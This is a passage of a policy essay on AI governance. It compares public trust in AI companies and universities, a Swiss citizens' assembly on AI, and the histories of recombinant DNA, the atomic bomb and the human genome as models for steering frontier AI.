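In the United States, Democrats and Republicans differ less over regulating AI than over most issues. Stanford HAI reports that 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought federal regulation wouldn't go far enough, and in each party fewer people feared it would go too far. The parties differ more over AI companies. By April 2026, average net trust in ten leading AI brands was about 18 among Republicans and 7 among Democrats, according to Laughlin. Views of the companies differ even more by income. Adults earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using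 AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22.

### Whether trust in universities would survive power

People may trust universities partly because universities can't make them do anything. Professors who warn about an AI model annoy the company that made it. If they could ban the model, they would also annoy its users and the politicians who like it.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI wasn't a polarised issue, but that respondents differed by party over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. General trust in scientists doesn't always extend to a disputed technology. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2016 survey in which only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood the health effects of genetically modified food very well, despite a scientific consensus that it was safe to eat.

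The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest thing to a test of how public trust in scientists changes when their advice shapes government rules, in this case rules that closed schools and businesses. Pew found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, with a much steeper fall among Republicans. Scientists lost trust even though their role was mostly to advise the officials who made the decisions. Other causes may have contributed, including false claims about vaccines.

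An institution can hold power without losing public trust. In 2018 Americans trusted the US military and university researchers about equally to develop AI, although the military has far more power. But Americans have long experience of a powerful military under elected leaders, and they have no experience of universities as regulators. Universities would probably keep more public trust by supplying evidence for decisions that elected officials make and have to defend.

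### A citizens' assembly on AI

Elections are an imprecise way to express a view on AI, since voters also have to weigh taxes, schools and other issues. Only 31% of people in OECD countries think the political system gives them a voice in their government's decisions. Citizens' assemblies are one attempt to give people more of a say. Organisers select ordinary residents partly by lot, give them time to hear from experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations.

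The EPFL AI Center held one in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. It started with 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered its survey. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery then chose 40 of them, so that the group would resemble the region's population in age, sex, education and political views.

Members spent the first weekend learning about AI and identifying the issues it raises. On the second, they chose the five most important issues, set objectives, drafted proposals and voted on them. Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical practice and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Several are specific enough for a legislator to turn into a bill, which is rarely true of survey answers. Members also became more favourable towards AI over the four days, though not towards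 letting it make decisions for them.

One proposal calls for lasting public funding of AI research and names EPFL and its Apertus model as possible recipients. EPFL's AI centre organised and partly funded the assembly, and one of its professors gave the opening talk on AI. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have reached the same view with another host. Still, a university that hopes to gain from the outcome isn't the ideal organiser.

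Selection is another weakness, because only one in 40 of the people invited was willing to attend, and those who were probably care more about AI or politics than their neighbours do. Weighting can correct for education or age, but not for interest in the subject. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had somewhat more success with its 78-member assembly in 2026. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, 7.5% of the 5,000 people invited applied.

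The Swiss proposals don't bind anyone, nor should they, because nobody elected the 40 members and the rest of the population can't remove them. An assembly can show what people might want after studying a question, but a legislature or a referendum has to authorise the result. In Ireland, for example, an assembly recommended removing the country's constitutional ban on most abortions, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

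Assemblies on AI have so far dealt mainly with how people and public bodies use it. In Washington state, 29 residents of Snohomish County spent about 40 hours on their county government's own use of AI (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for Britain. That assembly could take on harder questions, such as how far AI should be allowed to exceed human ability, which Altman and Brockman say society must decide. The North Rhine-Westphalia assembly finished in just under ten weeks, so an assembly could fit within the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei has proposed. Its members would need to see the companies' safety evidence, and only a law could guarantee them access.

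## Who steered earlier technologies

Earlier technologies help test the claims made for universities, governments and companies. In the 1970s academic biologists paused their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1940s the US government built the atomic bomb and then had to decide who would control nuclear energy. In the 1990s a public project and a company raced to read the human genome, the complete set of human DNA.

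### Recombinant DNA

The first warning came in 1971, in a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, told the class that she planned to put genes from a tumour-causing monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria could spread disease. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how such fears stopped the experiment. In 1973 John Morrow, a student in the same Stanford laboratory as Mertz, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to put frog genes into bacteria. Their success made the danger seem more immediate, but it also suggested bacteria could one day make drugs such as insulin.

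In July 1974 Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no power to enforce this, but Berg later said researchers everywhere had observed the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them.

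The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. This was faster than the EU's AI Act, but the guidelines were not law. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), they at first bound only NIH-funded research. Other federal agencies then applied them to their own grants. Universities had good reason to comply because they could otherwise lose their funding.

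Private firms without federal grants had no such reason to follow the NIH guidelines. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found no evidence that companies were breaking them, but NIH couldn't have penalised any that did. NIH's advisory committee began reviewing companies' plans for large-scale production in 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee seemed to approve projects it had no authority over. The committee had voted in 1979 to support compulsory rules for everyone, but the responsible cabinet secretary, Joseph Califano, kept the voluntary system.

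Companies had other reasons to be careful. A court could treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care if someone sued, and Congress might pass a law if firms behaved badly. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve such bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed. The history also credits federal agencies with compelling private laboratories to comply, but this is hard to reconcile with the two reports that Congress's advisers wrote at the time.

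The best-documented breach happened at a university. In 1977 researchers at UCSF were racing to clone the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the mistake, but eventually destroyed them. Universities also had money at stake by then. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the research pause that both men had signed up to. The university argued that the patent would make the technology safer because it could require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

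Local governments did more than NIH to bind companies. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA work for three months and asked a board of residents, including clerical workers and doctors, to study the danger. The city then passed rules that were stricter than NIH's and applied to companies as well as to Harvard and MIT. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that these rules helped the industry, because firms and their investors preferred a town with settled rules to one where residents might suddenly object to a new laboratory. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had such rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of those firms anyway, but the rules clearly didn't drive the industry out.

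### What historians think Asilomar achieved

Some people see Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. *Pathogen Security*, an article on biological research, argues that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early, and that NIH could update its guidelines as the evidence changed. NIH did relax them quickly, and by July 1981 it had exempted experiments with the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, which about 80% of studies used.

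The historian Susan Wright thinks the Asilomar conference was meant to avoid outside control. In a message reprinted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she calls it "an inherently political event" designed to support an earlier decision to let NIH develop voluntary controls. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would benefit from the technology and who would bear the risks, but they didn't. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Matthew Meselson, a prominent campaigner against biological weapons, was also absent.

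The Asilomar organisers justified leaving out biological weapons by pointing to a 1972 treaty that already banned them, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). This turned out to be a poor reason, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme and later used genetic engineering in it.

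However, a broader agenda might have prevented any agreement. One of the four non-scientists at Asilomar brought many of its leaders back 25 years later, along with historians and ethicists. They concluded that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers narrowed the questions (Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015)). The drawback of this narrow focus became clearer when genetically modified crops reached poorer countries, where farmers and governments often cared more about patents and livelihoods than about escaped bacteria. Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* argues that the scientists failed to anticipate these disputes.

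Nobody can say how many people the precautions protected. The research caused no epidemic, and later experiments suggested that most of it had never been very dangerous. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists can act cautiously when they don't know the risk than that self-regulation prevents disasters. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes the meeting's reputation as "near-mythic". That seems fair, since NIH had mostly lifted the conference's rules within about six years.

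### Nuclear weapons and energy

Physicists also saw the nuclear danger first, but they failed to contain it themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, he urged colleagues abroad to keep their results secret so that Germany couldn't use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had largely drafted, warning President Franklin Roosevelt about a possible German bomb.

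The government responded to Einstein's letter by forming a committee and providing $6,000 for experiments. In 1942 the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. The project tested the first bomb in July 1945, less than six years after the letter. No university or company could have paid for this or would have had a reason to.

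Universities and companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb. Under a government contract, the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. The university handled administration such as salaries and purchasing, and at first most of its leaders didn't know what the laboratory was for. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Neither the university nor DuPont had a say in how the government used the bomb.

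Some scientists tried to influence the decision to use the atomic bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. But four senior scientists who advised the government, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Harry Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. Even a united group of scientists might have failed, since the army controlled their only route to the president.

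The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak to Congress and the public. The War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run the nuclear programme. Many scientists lobbied against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed within a year of Hiroshima. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also gave the government ownership of nearly all nuclear material and the plants that made it. Private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

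Civilian control in the United States didn't stop the arms race. The United States proposed international control of nuclear energy in 1946, but it and the Soviet Union couldn't agree whether inspections or disarmament should come first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos.

Like NIH, which regulated research it existed to promote, the commission also had conflicting duties, because it was supposed to make nuclear power both successful and safe. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator. Working for the government also didn't protect scientists who gave unwelcome advice. Oppenheimer opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the commission withdrew his security clearance. It cited his character and his past associations with Communists, but his advice on the hydrogen bomb featured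 heavily in the case against him.

### The human genome

The main dispute over the human genome was about ownership. The US government and its partners began the Human Genome Project in 1990, expecting it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public agency, sought private rights over some of the data by applying for patents on gene fragments that one of its scientists, Craig Venter, had found. James Watson, who led NIH's part of the project, was among those who objected, and he resigned the following year. NIH dropped the applications in 1994.

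In February 1996 the leaders of the main sequencing laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new DNA sequences longer than 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. These Bermuda principles had no legal force. But a few funders, chiefly NIH, the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of the work and adopted the principles as policy, so a laboratory that withheld its data would have risked its grants.

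Venter had left NIH by then, and in 1998 he started a company, Celera, backed by a maker of scientific instruments. Celera said it would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million and planned to sell access to the results. The Wellcome Trust responded within days by greatly increasing its funding, and the public project brought forward its target for a first draft. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

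Competition from Celera clearly sped up the public Human Genome Project. Celera's budget was about a tenth the size, but it is less clear that the company was ten times as efficient, because the public budget also covered years of developing methods and sequencing other organisms, and Celera used the public data to help assemble its own version of the genome.

The Bermuda principles worked against Celera's business, because every day the public project gave away more of what the company wanted to sell. Celera soon turned to developing drugs, and in 2005 it put its data in a public database. In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were already public. She estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, even though they lasted only about two years for any gene.

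The Human Genome Project's open data didn't stop companies from patenting individual genes, which they could do until the Supreme Court ruled against patents on naturally occurring DNA in 2013. The project spent part of its budget from the start on studying problems such as genetic discrimination, but Congress didn't ban such discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, five years after the project finished.

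### Leung's study and the choice of cases

Jade Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, came a year after the talk in which she argued that companies should lead. In it, she looked for a general pattern across technologies that have many uses, great economic value and importance for national security. Her model follows states, firms and researchers as a technology moves from early research to commercial growth and then to maturity. At each stage, she examined what each group wanted, what resources and constraints it had, and where the groups cooperated or clashed.

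Leung rated seven technologies and chose to study aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography as they developed in the United States. She left out nuclear technology because it has too few uses to resemble AI. In her cases, states came to depend on firms for the most advanced technology. As the technology matured, states tried to stop firms and researchers from passing it to foreign adversaries.

For AI, she predicted that some firms would refuse to work with the state on ethical grounds while others would readily agree, and that researchers would lose political influence. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic and quick agreement with OpenAI partly support the first prediction, although Anthropic had refused only some military uses. The prediction about researchers is harder to judge. The July letter on pacing AI got wide attention, but the government has not adopted a common limit on the pace.

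These later events are a better test of the model than Leung's historical cases. She built the model from existing research and intuition, then refined it as she studied those cases, so it was likely to fit them.

Recombinant DNA, nuclear technology and the genome are an even less systematic sample. They are famous, mostly American cases in which somebody made a serious attempt to steer the technology. Choosing different cases could make any institution look better or worse. Leaded petrol, for example, would make companies look worse, because for decades the industry paid for most of the research on the fuel's safety.

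The 1974 pause in some recombinant DNA experiments shows that scientists in competing laboratories can hold back together, and the Manhattan Project shows that a government can lead at the technical frontier. These examples disprove any claim that such efforts are impossible, but the three cases here can't show how often they succeed or what would have happened without them.

### How AI differs

| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Human genome, 1998 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
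|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the expertise | Mostly universities | Academics and engineers working for the government | Public laboratories and Celera | Mostly AI companies |
| Who pays | Mostly government agencies | US government | Governments, a charity and Celera's investors | Investors and customers |
| How easily it copies | Any skilled laboratory can repeat the method | Each bomb needs scarce material from huge plants | Data copy almost instantly | Trained models copy almost instantly, but training a new one takes a huge data centre |
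| How visible the work is | Easy to hide, though most researchers publish | Secret, but with large plants and detectable tests | Public data appear daily, while Celera's stay private | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Commercial stakes | Small but growing | Almost none | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The most important difference is probably who pays for the research. NIH and the Wellcome Trust could set conditions because laboratories depended on their money. OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on research grants, and Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than change its terms. Funding conditions could still work for university researchers who use publicly funded computers, but those researchers don't build frontier AI.

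The commercial stakes also make a new Asilomar less likely. Most of the biologists who paused in 1974 risked losing a few months' work, while an AI company that pauses risks losing customers and being unable to pay for its data centres. South Seattle Emerald doubts that even biologists could repeat the meeting today, because so many of them now have money at stake. AI researchers did hold a conference at Asilomar in 2017 and drew up 23 principles, one of which asked developers to cooperate so that they wouldn't cut corners on safety in a race. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the principles and went on to run competing AI companies. No funder made the principles a condition of support.

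AI chips offer a closer parallel to nuclear control. Like enriched uranium, they are scarce physical goods that only a few plants can make, so governments can restrict them. But unlike a bomb, which uses up its material, a trained model can run repeatedly on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chip controls can therefore limit who builds the next frontier model, but they do much less to limit who uses an existing one once it has been stolen or published. Inspections would also be harder, because a reactor's fuel leaves physical traces, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look from the outside much like one answering customers' questions.

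The ease of copying AI models also limits how far the Bermuda principles can apply to them. Publishing the human genome endangered very few people, but publishing the weights of a model like Mythos would give its hacking abilities to anyone with enough chips. It would be safer for companies to publish the results of safety tests within days. Because the companies do not all depend on one funder, a government would have to require this by law, much as Cambridge's rules applied to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.
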